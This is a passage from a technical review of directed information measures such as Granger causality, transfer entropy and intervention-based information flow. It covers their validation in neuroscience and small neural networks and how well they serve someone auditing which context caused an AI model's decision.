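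Alice sends the message to Bob, but the Granger causality is larger from Bob to Alice. Each correction Alice sends equals her previous transmission minus the change in Bob's estimate. The −0.5 above, for example, is −2 − (10.5 − 12). A regression on both Alice's past transmissions and Bob's past replies therefore predicts her next transmission exactly, while a regression on her past transmissions alone cannot, because they do not include the latest noise. Adding Bob's replies reduces the error variance to zero, which makes the Granger causality from Bob to Alice infinite. The Granger causality from Alice to Bob is finite because new noise that past values cannot predict affects each of Bob's estimates.

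Venkatesh and Grover also built a stationary version, in which the number drifts over time and both channels are noisy, with more noise in the forward channel. The value was still larger from receiver to sender than from sender to receiver. They stress that this happens even without hidden variables, measurement noise or estimation error.

Granger causality correctly detects Bob's influence here, because his replies determine what Alice sends. But the size of an influence is not evidence of where the content came from. In Venkatesh and Grover's analogy, twenty questions, the guesser's questions shape every answer, but the answerer knows the object. An agent with a search tool is in a similar position. Its query almost completely determines the results, while its next action depends on them only loosely, so the measured influence may well be larger from agent to tool even when a retrieved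 document decided the outcome. To address this, Venkatesh and colleagues propose a measure called M-information flow, which tracks information about one specified message M.

### Information transfer and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that much of the confusion comes from using one word for two quantities. Information transfer is how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination, while causal effect is how much changing the source would alter the destination. They measure transfer with transfer entropy and effect with "information flow", a measure from Ay and Polani's *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006).

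Ay and Polani start from the way hydrologists trace water, by putting dye in a river and looking for it downstream. Their measure is the information that Y would contain about X if someone set X to values drawn from its usual distribution:

I(X → Y) = Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y | do(x)) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(y | do(x)) / p*(y) ]

Here p*(y) is the average of p(y | do(x)) over those values of x. A second version also fixes other variables by intervention. In the common-driver system, the flow from X to Y is correctly 0, because Y remains a coin toss whatever value someone gives X.

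In one of their examples, two series start at opposite values and alternate, so one is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other is 1, 0, 1, 0. Each series may be copying the other at every step, or it may be reversing its own last value and ignoring the other. Both mechanisms produce the same record, and transfer entropy is 0 in both cases because each series can be predicted from its own past. Information flow from one series to the other is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if they do not.

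Lizier and Prokopenko found the same split in rule 54, a cellular automaton in which patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background. In the background, local transfer entropy was close to zero because each cell's past already predicted its future, but the cells still depended on their neighbours and information flow was strong. Transfer entropy was high in the gliders, where information flow was no higher than in the background. Averaged over the automaton, transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits and information flow was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy was also positive from cells two places away, although under the rule those cells cannot have any effect within one step.

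Information flow is the more relevant quantity for an audit, but measuring it usually requires intervention. Ay and Polani illustrate this with a coin toss W that X and Y both copy. If Z copies X, the flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit. If Z instead copies X only when X and Y agree, and otherwise tosses a coin, the flow is 0.31 bits. X and Y always agree in normal operation, so an auditor could not distinguish the two cases using logs of any length.

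Intervention also does not remove the problems of redundancy and synergy. In the three-series exclusive-or system, setting X alone leaves Z equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the information flow from X to Z is 0 bits. Fixing Y as well raises it to 1 bit. James and colleagues had conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure would share this weakness. The refund agent from the first section shows the problem with redundancy. Lizier and Prokopenko define a local version of information flow that scores a single event. An auditor could apply it to an email by including the email in half the runs and the memory in all of them. In version 1, where either item is enough, the email's score for a refund is log<sub>2</sub>(0.90/0.85), or 0.08 bits. Without the memory, it would be 0.91 bits.

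### Replies to the objections

Some defenders of directed measures recommend conditioning on every other recorded source. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) uses this idea in a method for mapping whole networks, and Lizier and Prokopenko consider it the next best option when nobody can intervene. In rule 54, transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour and on only one past step of the cell itself was 0.521 bits, almost identical to the information flow of 0.523. However, the analyst must condition on the right set of causes, which is usually what the analysis is meant to find. The data must also include cases that separate one cause from another. In Lizier and Prokopenko's example, a short circuit can start a fire, but if the records contain no case of a short circuit near inflammable material without another trigger present, transfer entropy cannot link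 it to the fire.

Conditioning on more sources can create a false link. Let A and B be hidden coin tosses. One step later, X copies A and another series, Z, records A ⊕ B. One step after that, Y copies B. X has no effect on Y and, taken alone, gives no information about it. But X and Z together determine B, so the transfer entropy from X to Y conditioned on Z is 1 bit. Conditioning on everything in the log is therefore not a safe rule when the log omits a relevant variable.

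Another reply is to keep the measures but separate their components. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, extend partial information decomposition to two series with two futures. They find that transfer entropy is a sum of four terms, and they count only one of these as genuine transfer. *Modes of Information Flow* instead uses an idea from cryptography. It counts information as flowing from X alone to the extent that two people, one who sees X's past and one who sees Y's present, could agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper who knew Y's past could not work out. In practice, the paper computes an upper bound on this amount.

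Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the parts, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. Ordinary information theory does not fix the value of R, and the other three amounts depend on it. Williams and Beer's own formula gives 1 bit of redundancy to two independent bits when the target is the pair of them. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no decomposition can combine three properties that ordinary information has: amounts that are never negative, a chain rule for the target, and results that do not change when one relabels the values. The problem is worse with three or more sources. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems whose parts are identical under the standard scheme but whose totals differ. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three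 and 166 with four.

Even if researchers agreed on a decomposition, it would not help with the common driver, because it would describe only the statistics of the recordings, and Liardi and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. A decomposition can help explain why a score is high or low, but it cannot make the score evidence of an effect.

The remaining reply is to claim only that transfer entropy measures how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. James and colleagues do not object to this use, and Lizier and Prokopenko defend transfer entropy on similar terms. This position is sound, but it does not answer the auditor's question of which earlier context caused the decision.

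### Networks with full access

Some of these problems disappear when the auditor has the model's weights, because a single pass through the network has no hidden inputs or sensor noise. But shared input can still mislead the auditor. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that operate separately. If two heads in different layers both respond to the same word in the prompt, the earlier head's output will predict the later head's across many prompts, even if no information passes between them.

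The objections from redundancy and synergy also remain. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured both between pairs of attention heads while several language models worked through prompts from six categories of cognitive task, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that researchers use pairs because a decomposition over all units is intractable. Pairs can miss a lot of information. For example, if an output is the exclusive-or of three units, any two of them give no information about it. The same paper reports that disabling synergistic heads disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks, compared with disabling redundant ones. This intervention provides the best evidence that the ranking is meaningful.

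Full access also exposes a problem that noise mostly prevents in brains. A network's units are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes how information measures can then miss a causal influence. Suppose Z is a coin toss, X copies Z, and Y copies X. X determines Y completely, but once we know Z, knowing X adds no information about Y, so I(X ; Y | Z) = 0. The paper shows that transfer entropy and directed information can fail in the same way, because Y's past may already reveal what X was. Ay and Polani's measure also drops to zero if we fix Z by intervention, since X then has only one possible value.

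In a language model, Z is the prompt. Conditioning on the whole prompt fixes every activation in the pass that reads it, so one unit's activation adds no information about another's, even where overwriting one of them would reverse the decision. Janzing and colleagues propose cutting the connection from X to Y and feeding Y a random value drawn independently from X's usual distribution. They measure the connection's strength as the divergence between the system's original probabilities and those after the cut. In the copying example, the strength is 1 bit, because Y always matches X before the cut and matches it only half the time afterwards.

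Text that the model writes before deciding is a partial exception, because the sampler draws it at random. If the auditor runs the same prompt many times, the written reasoning will vary and may predict the decision. But a sentence that predicts refusal may only appear alongside another sentence that causes the refusal.

The auditor can also restore some uncertainty by varying the prompts, but the scores then depend on which prompts the auditor chooses. Venkatesh and colleagues make this point about vision experiments. Suppose a researcher shows pictures that each have one of two shapes and one of two colours, and the four combinations appear with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Shape and colour are then correlated, so a connection that carries only shape will seem to carry colour as well, even though the researcher observes the whole system. Showing the four combinations equally often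 removes the problem. An auditor who writes the test prompts can do this, but one who works from past decisions cannot change how often each combination occurred.

### Logs of many decisions

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model refuses 70% of applicants with missed payments and 10% of the others. The bank's software also adds a debt-advice document to the context for 80% of applicants with missed payments and 10% of the others, and the document has no effect on the model. In an invented log of 1,000 applications, the result would be:

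| Applicant | Document | Applications | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Yes | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| Missed payments | No | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| No missed payments | Yes | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| No missed payments | No | 720 | 72 | 10% |

An auditor who looked only at the document would find that the model refused 120 of the 240 applicants who had it, or 50%, and 100 of the 760 who did not, or 13%. The overall refusal rate is 22%, so for a refused applicant with the document, the local information from document to refusal is log<sub>2</sub>(0.50/0.22), or about 1.2 bits. That is not far below the 1.7 bits for the missed payments. The model read about the missed payments and they are in the log, so nothing is hidden in this example.

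Splitting the log by missed payments shows that the document is irrelevant, but the auditor has to know which split to make. A real context has thousands of features that might matter, including the applicant's phrasing, and no log contains every combination of them. If the auditor conditions on too few features, confounders remain, but conditioning on the entire context leaves a single case in each group, with nothing to compare it to, which is the determinism problem again. If the software had added the document for every applicant with missed payments and for nobody else, no calculation on the log could separate the document's effect from that of the missed payments.

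Janzing and colleagues use a vaccine example to show how randomization removes confounding. Elderly people ask for the vaccine more often, and it also fails more often in elderly people, so the infection records of those who chose to have it are misleading. Giving the vaccine at random removes the link between age and vaccination. The auditor of the loan model can similarly add the document to a random half of the 1,000 logged applications, remove it from the rest, and run the model again. The refusal rate would be about 22% in both halves. An auditor without the model cannot make this comparison, and would have to show from evidence outside the log how the software chose which applicants got the document.

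## Tests in brains and simulations with a known answer

Coin-toss systems prove that directed measures can fail, but they don't show how often the measures fail on the kind of data people analyse. Neuroscientists have tested the measures on simulated brain scans, rats with a known seizure source, a computer chip, and a worm whose neurons they can switch on one at a time. The measures often gave wrong answers for several reasons, only some of which apply to a language model's logs.

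### Simulated brain scans

The best-known comparison is *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011) by Smith, Miller and colleagues. They simulated activity in networks with known connections, turned it into artificial fMRI signals under 28 sets of conditions, and tested many methods on those signals. Partial correlation, which doesn't show the direction of a connection, was among the best at finding which regions were connected. Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, did very poorly. Finding a connection's direction was harder than detecting that it existed.

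Timing explains much of this. Signals pass between brain regions in tens of milliseconds, whereas a scanner usually takes an image every second or so and measures a blood-flow response that lasts several seconds. According to *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*, the best Granger variant in the comparison analyzed regions two at a time and used data from no more than one image back.

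Results like these also depend on the simulator. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* uses the same simulator in a later comparison, adding feedback loops and networks based on macaque wiring. It acknowledges that the realism of any simulator is "at least open to question".

### Seizures in rats

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, studied rats in which they had good reason to know where seizures began. The strain has spontaneous absence seizures, about one a minute at rest, and earlier recordings had traced them to a patch of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The team scanned six rats to test whether fMRI alone would identify the cortex as the driver, rather than the thalamus or the striatum, two regions deeper in the brain. They also recorded from electrodes implanted in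 the same three regions of five rats.

They applied Granger causality first to the fMRI signals and then to estimates of the underlying neural activity, with the effects of blood flow removed. Each number in the table is the Granger causality in the stronger direction minus that in the weaker one, for the whole group of rats.

| Pair of regions | Raw fMRI | Blood-flow effects removed | Implanted electrodes |
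|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum drives (0.047) | Cortex drives (0.017) | Cortex drives |
| Cortex and thalamus | No direction (0.000) | Cortex drives (0.032) | Cortex drives |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives (0.011) | Striatum drives (0.010) | No consistent direction |

The raw analysis therefore identified the wrong source, and its largest error was also its most statistically significant result (p < 0.001). The error arose because the blood-flow response in the cortex was unusually slow. It lasted about 21 seconds at half its height, compared with 7 in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum, so the cortex's fMRI signal lagged behind the others even though the cortex became active first. A significance test cannot detect this problem, because the striatum's signal did help to predict the cortex's.

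Dynamic causal modelling, which includes blood flow in its equations, also identified the cortex as the driver at group level. It was less reliable for single animals. In two of the six rats, the best model had the striatum as the driver, although in one of them the margin was too small to be conclusive.

The study is small, and its electrode evidence also consists of recordings. On average, spikes peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds earlier than in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds earlier than in the striatum, but in one rat the thalamus peaked first. David and colleagues also cite unpublished experiments that strengthen the case for the cortex, in which a drug that silenced the cortical patch suppressed the seizures.

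An auditor of a single model does not face this problem, because the text that the model reads and writes has an exact order. An auditor who merges the logs of several services might face it, because if one service writes its entries late, its actions will seem to follow events that they caused.

### The Stokes and Purdon dispute

Some false results come from the software. In *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data* (2015), Stokes showed that a common way of computing Granger causality could produce badly wrong values, and he and Patrick Purdon published the criticism in a journal in 2017. They focused mainly on the economist John Geweke's version of the measure, which splits the influence by frequency. Neuroscientists use it to test, for example, whether one brain region drives another at 40 cycles per second.

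The common method fits the two regressions separately. Schamberg and Coleman noted that the smaller regression, which leaves out X's past, may need an unlimited history even when a short history is enough for the full regression. Using a short history for both biases the estimate, while using a long history makes it very uncertain. Stokes found spurious peaks and valleys in the estimates, and even negative values, which the true quantity can never take.

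Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, describe one of the test systems, which had three simulated nodes that oscillated at 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second. The first node drove the second, which drove the third. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, simulated this system 10,000 times, with 500 observations each time. They fitted only the full regression and derived the smaller one from it mathematically. The negative values disappeared, and bias and variance were much lower. They added that researchers had known about the problem since 2006 and that their own free software, released in 2012, already avoided it.

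Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted that a single fit solves the problem, which settles this part of the dispute. They also apologised for misdescribing the software. But they pointed out, as Faes and colleagues had, that many analysts still fit the regressions separately, so a reader of any published Granger result should check which method produced it.

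The second criticism is that Granger causality from X to Y does not depend on Y's own dynamics, which include how strongly and for how long Y responds. Suppose X is random noise with variance 1, and each value of Y is a fixed fraction of Y's previous value, plus X's previous value, plus separate noise with variance 1. The variance of the error in predicting Y is 2 without X's past and 1 with it, so Granger causality is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the fraction is. If the fraction is 0, raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit for a single step. If it is 0.95, the effect fades slowly and adds up to 20 units over time.

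Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious flaw, because neuroscientists usually want to explain the activity they see in the receiving region, such as an oscillation at a certain frequency. Barnett and colleagues reply that the independence was already known and is not a problem, because Granger causality was never meant to describe a mechanism. To study mechanisms, they recommend dynamic causal modelling, provided the researcher has a few well-supported hypotheses to compare. They regard Granger causality as an effect size for directed information flow, suited to exploring data without such hypotheses. A 2013 paper by Barrett and Barnett is titled *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*.

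The word "effect" is misleading here, since most people would take it to mean what happens to Y if someone changes X. In the example, that effect can be 1 or 20 while Granger causality stays at 0.69. Halving the variance of Y's separate noise would raise Granger causality to ln 3, or 1.10, without changing how X acts on Y. The measure therefore doesn't show the mechanism or how much an intervention on X would change Y.

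The two sides agree about the mathematics and disagree only about its use. Stokes and Purdon expect that researchers who report "information flow" will interpret it as a mechanism, however it is defined. They seem right, and the risk is at least as great in an audit, where the reader wants somebody or something to hold responsible.

Both sides also accept that other problems remain, including nonlinear or time-varying relations and outside influences. *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2017) adds measurement noise and sampling rates. It cites a 2013 paper by Seth, Chorley and Barnett, which reported that Granger causality in fMRI can in theory work despite the blood-flow response, but not with slow sampling. The scanner in the rat study took one image every three seconds.

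### A microprocessor

When researchers can record a system completely, slow sampling and hidden activity cannot explain errors. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) analysed the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run its original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip booted Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then applied standard neuroscience methods.

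To test for Granger causality, they averaged the switching activity within each of five areas of the chip, to imitate the electrical signals that neuroscientists record from patches of brain, and tested each link while conditioning on the other areas. The analysis correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits, and that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although decoding is independent, and it found no influence from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall, although the accumulator "obviously affects" them.

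Jonas and Kording's test shows that someone who knew nothing about the chip could not have told the true links from the false ones. It doesn't show that every analysis of the chip must fail, because they give no error rate and averaging over whole areas discards most of the information in a complete recording.

Intervention gave results that were true but easy to misread. When the researchers disabled transistors one at a time, 1,560 proved necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none. Some were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter for that game and not for the others. Disabling a transistor showed whether a game needed it but not what the transistor does, so a careless analyst might conclude that one of them was specifically for Donkey Kong. An auditor who disables part of a neural network can make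 the same mistake.

### Strongly connected circuits

*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) examines a more general source of error. In a strongly recurrent network, activity circulates through many loops, so neurons with no direct connection can be highly correlated. Das and Fiete found that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every neuron tended to report connections between such neurons. The errors arise when the equations used for the analysis differ from those of the real circuit, as they always do in practice.

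Even when every variable is recorded, a regression can identify the wrong cause. Suppose U causes both X and Y, and each equals the square of U plus some noise. If U is as likely to be positive as negative, a linear regression shows no relation between U and Y. X still predicts Y, so X looks like the cause even though U is in the data.

Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, measured how much such a mismatch can matter. They simulated 20 neurons with nonlinear responses for 5,000 time steps, recorded every neuron, and scored several methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing scores 0.5. Three methods built on linear regressions of the kind used for Granger causality scored between 0.48 and 0.60. Kinger and colleagues' own method, which makes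 no assumption about the form of the responses, scored 0.83.

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that when unrecorded activity is correlated over time, it causes larger errors in systems with stronger coupling. Brain circuits tend to keep working when their properties change. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses research by Kispersky and colleagues in which the mechanisms behind this robustness caused Granger analysis to fail.

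Part of this concern applies to language models. Activations in a large network can be highly correlated, and no simple regression matches the computation that produced them. A single pass through a transformer has no loops, but an agent that keeps reading its own output creates one.

### Stimulating neurons directly

The most direct check is to stimulate one neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this throughout the head of the roundworm in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to a focused laser and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for half a second or less, and recorded the others. They tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict test for a response.

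The atlas agreed only loosely with the wiring diagram. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons without one, but many directly connected pairs showed no response. The researchers also used the wiring diagram, including every indirect path, to simulate how strongly each neuron would respond. The simulation's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

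Some of the missing influence travels through chemicals that neurons release and that drift to other cells. Even a complete wiring diagram omits this route. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that cannot release most of these chemicals normally, three of the strongest responses became weaker or vanished. A screen of the whole atlas found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through such chemicals. A list of the messages between an agent's components could have a similar gap if its designer overlooked a file that two of them share.

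The atlas has limits as ground truth. It records total influence over all paths, not direct connections. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic changes had made them less active than normal worms. Randi and colleagues regard 1,310 as a lower bound because many pairs gave too little evidence either way.

Kinger and colleagues used the atlas to test several statistical methods on recordings from 21 other worms. Each recording lasted four minutes, at four images a second, and the analysis covered 80 neurons or left–right neuron pairs. The table gives each method's AUROC against the wiring diagram and against the atlas.

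| Method | Wiring diagram | Stimulation atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Kinger and colleagues' method | 0.581 | 0.637 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.576 | 0.596 |
| Correlation with a time lag | 0.568 | 0.571 |
| Granger causality | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| Graphical lasso (a form of partial correlation) | 0.516 | 0.533 |

Granger causality was hardly better than ordinary correlation at predicting the effects of stimulation, and worse at predicting the wiring. Some of the error must come from the atlas and from differences between the two groups of worms, and images taken four times a second miss anything faster than 250 milliseconds. But the worm is a favourable case for neuroscience because researchers can record a large share of its neurons, and even there the directed measure added almost nothing to an undirected one.

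Predicting recordings from stimulation worked better. Randi and colleagues used the measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms, and their predictions were more accurate than those from the wiring diagram.

In people, researchers can sometimes stimulate the brain through electrodes that surgeons have implanted to locate the source of epilepsy. They send a brief pulse through one electrode and measure the responses at the others, called cortico-cortical evoked potentials. These responses are good evidence that a signal spread from one place to another. But surgeons place the electrodes where the patient needs them, so coverage is incomplete, and each pulse activates many neurons. Mehler and Kording make the general point in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (2018) that stimulation undeniably causes something,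 but it is hard to say through which neural path. The problem with lesions is that the brain usually compensates for the damage.

### Perturbing a surrogate brain

Researchers can rarely stimulate a whole human brain region by region, so some stimulate a model of it instead. In *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, Luo and colleagues (2025) train an artificial neural network to predict a brain's next state from its recent states. They then slightly change the activity of one region in the trained network and measure how its predictions for the other regions change. On simulated data with known connections, this method, called Neural Perturbational Inference, worked better than Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling. On human fMRI data, it produced a map that resembled the responses to real electrical stimulation.

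The method can handle nonlinear relations that a linear regression would miss, but it is still vulnerable to confounding because the surrogate is trained only on recordings. In the earlier common-driver system, where hidden coin tosses U reach X one step before Y, a surrogate trained on X and Y would learn to predict Y from X. Nudging X would then change the surrogate's prediction but not the real Y. The nudge intervenes only on the surrogate, so it shows what the surrogate's predictions depend on.

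Recording U might not help. U's earlier value and X's latest value are always the same bit, so a surrogate can predict Y perfectly from either one, and the training data cannot determine which one it uses. Nudging X also creates a combination of U and X that never occurred in the data, so the response depends on how the surrogate generalises.

Simulations in which every region is visible cannot reveal errors caused by hidden drivers, so the comparison with real stimulation is the more valuable part of the validation. The worm results give a rough idea of what to expect. Kinger and colleagues also train a network on recordings and use it to estimate how much a small change in one neuron would alter another. This method is close to perturbing a surrogate, and it scored 0.637 against real stimulation. Kinger and colleagues prove that unrecorded neurons bias such estimates unless the hidden activity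 meets special conditions.

If a provider has retired a model, an auditor might try the same approach by training a substitute on the old logs and changing its inputs. In the version of the loan example where the debt-advice document and missed payments always occur together, the substitute could match every logged decision while relying on the document, which the original model had ignored. Removing the document would then reverse the substitute's refusals and could wrongly convince the auditor that the document had caused the original model's refusals.

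### Recommendations for causal claims

Neuroscientists disagree about how much one can conclude from recordings alone. Mehler and Kording, the most sceptical, argue that methods for estimating effective connectivity "cannot meaningfully get at causality due to massive confounding", and they urge neuroscientists to adopt the standards of causal inference used in other fields. They are more hopeful about systems that researchers can record exhaustively, because the confounders can then be observed, but they cite Das and Fiete's work as a reason to expect serious difficulty even there.

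Reid and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, are less pessimistic. They accept that correlations have major limitations as evidence of causes but argue that correlations can still reduce the number of plausible causal explanations, and they recommend choosing measures that rule out more of them. The two positions are compatible if one treats the result as a shortlist of possible explanations. Kinger and colleagues similarly describe their own output as circuit hypotheses for others to test.

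Researchers who found particular errors give more specific advice. David and colleagues want fMRI studies to remove blood-flow effects or show that blood flow behaves the same way in every region. Stokes and Purdon ask analysts to publish the fitted model with the causality values, because the values are worthless if the model is inadequate. Randi and colleagues conclude that measuring responses to stimulation is crucial for interpreting neural function.

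An auditor can follow most of this advice with little effort. The auditor can use a directed measure to choose which of a thousand pieces of context to examine first, then change those pieces and rerun the model. If a rerun isn't possible, the auditor should report the finding as a prediction and list the confounders that could have produced it.

Jonas and Kording add that researchers should test their methods on complex man-made systems before trusting them on brains. They suggest the microprocessor and also point to artificial neural networks, which scientists are already trying to reverse-engineer.

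## Tests in artificial networks where every connection is known

Researchers with full access to an artificial network can alter its parts to check whether a measure computed from recordings correctly identifies which parts matter. But most of the networks tested this way are tiny, and the few studies of language models rank the model's components rather than the pieces of its context.

### Information flow and the effect of cutting a connection

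Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) asked in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* whether brain recordings could show doctors which connections to alter in disorders such as addiction. Suitable recordings were scarce, so they tested the idea on small artificial neural networks trained on biased data.

They used their own measure, M-information flow. For a unit V and a message M it is

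F<sub>M</sub>(V) = max<sub>S</sub> I(M ; V | S)

V and S stand for activations across many inputs, and S can be any set of other units in the same layer, including the empty set. Taking the maximum over these sets detects synergy. For example, if M and R are separate coin tosses, and one unit holds R while another holds M ⊕ R, both units have a flow of 1 bit. The drawback is the number of sets to try. A unit in a layer of six has five neighbours, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 sets, while an attention head in a layer of 32 heads has 2<sup>31</sup>, or about two billion.

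All of a unit's outgoing connections carry the same activation, so Venkatesh and colleagues score each connection by multiplying the unit's flow by the size of the connection's weight. They admit that this is a heuristic.

They also give two examples in which the flow of information about M doesn't match the effect of removing a unit. In the first, a unit carries a lot of information about M, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing. In the second, M is 0 or 1, and a downstream unit outputs M + W if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0 the output equals M, and when W is below −1 the output is always 0. W is independent of M and so carries no information about it, but W controls whether M reaches the output. If W is removed, the output always equals M. A setting that turns an agent's email filter on or off could work the same way.

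Because theory offered no guarantee, Venkatesh and colleagues ran experiments. M was either the correct answer or a protected attribute such as sex. They measured the bias of a network by how well its output revealed the attribute, and used three sources of data:

- In the synthetic data, the attribute strongly influenced two of the three input features.
- The Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, asks whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers resampled it so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes.
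- For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network had to distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the attribute was whether the digit was even.

The researchers trained 100 networks from different random starting weights and gradually weakened the units or connections with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by about 2. When they chose targets by the opposite ratio, bias rose. In a further check on the census data, random targets gave results between the two, so the flows did help in choosing what to weaken.

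They predicted the effect of cutting one particular connection less well. The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change in bias or accuracy after cutting it, for the first and last layers of connections that the researchers measured. A negative correlation means cutting connections with more flow tended to cause larger falls.

| Network | Hidden units | Bias, first layer | Bias, last layer | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, last layer |
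|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | −0.47 | −0.03 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Census, small | 3 | −0.52 | −0.18 | −0.77 | −0.11 |
| Census, larger | 6 | −0.62 | −0.10 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| MNIST | 30 | −0.04 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

Even the strongest correlation, −0.77, explains only about 60% of the variance, and −0.47 explains 22%. In the MNIST network, no layer had a correlation stronger than −0.19, which explains less than 4%. Part of each correlation may also come from the weights, since cutting a large weight usually has a bigger effect than cutting a small one.

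Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last layer to redundancy. The network has two output units that encode the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting a connection to one has little effect. They suggest that no single connection mattered much in the MNIST network. Weakening several parts of it at once still gave a trade-off like those in the smaller networks.

They answer yes to the question in their title, which seems fair for networks with three to six hidden units. The MNIST result gives reason for caution about larger networks, although it also relied on a cruder estimate of information. The smallest networks had 15 connections, while a modest language model has billions.

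### Recovering the wiring from recordings

A less demanding test is whether a measure can find which units affect which. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami ran this test in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019), using circuits produced by simulated evolution. Each circuit had 16 on-or-off neurons joined by two-input logic gates. Some circuits evolved to detect the direction of movement, others to work out where a sound came from. The researchers analysed the 98 motion circuits and 71 sound circuits that did their task perfectly.

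Researchers recorded every neuron on every possible input and computed the transfer entropy between each pair of neurons, counting any value above zero as a link. They then compared these links with an influence map derived from the gates.

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of absent links reported as real | 6.4% | 15.0% |
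| Correct links reported per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links reported per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

More than half of the reported links were false, even though the false-alarm rates look low. Most of the 256 ordered pairs in a circuit have no link, so false alarms on a small share of those pairs can outnumber the real links. An auditor would have the same problem if only three of 1,000 pieces of context mattered. A false-alarm rate of 6.4% would make about 64 irrelevant pieces appear to matter.

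Some of the false links ran from effect to cause, which can happen when signals repeat regularly. Many of the missed links involved exclusive-or gates, as the theory predicts. Transfer entropy also misses some influence in more ordinary gates. If both inputs to an AND gate are coin tosses, its output has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, but transfer entropy assigns only 0.31 bits to each input.

These recordings had no noise and no hidden neurons, and the researchers knew that each state depended only on the one before. Few real analyses have such good data. However, the researchers used only the pairwise measure, and conditioning on other neurons might have removed some false links and recovered some of the missed ones. The two tasks also needed different mixtures of gates, so an error rate measured on one task does not reliably predict the error rate on another.

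In *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) simulated a brain-like network that chooses between left and right. It has two sensory units, two motor units, one unit that inhibits others and one that tracks uncertainty. The network is multistable, meaning it can settle into any of several stable states, which correspond to its choices. They ran 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty and applied Granger causality between units, conditioning on the other units. They used short sliding time windows because the method assumes that relations stay constant.

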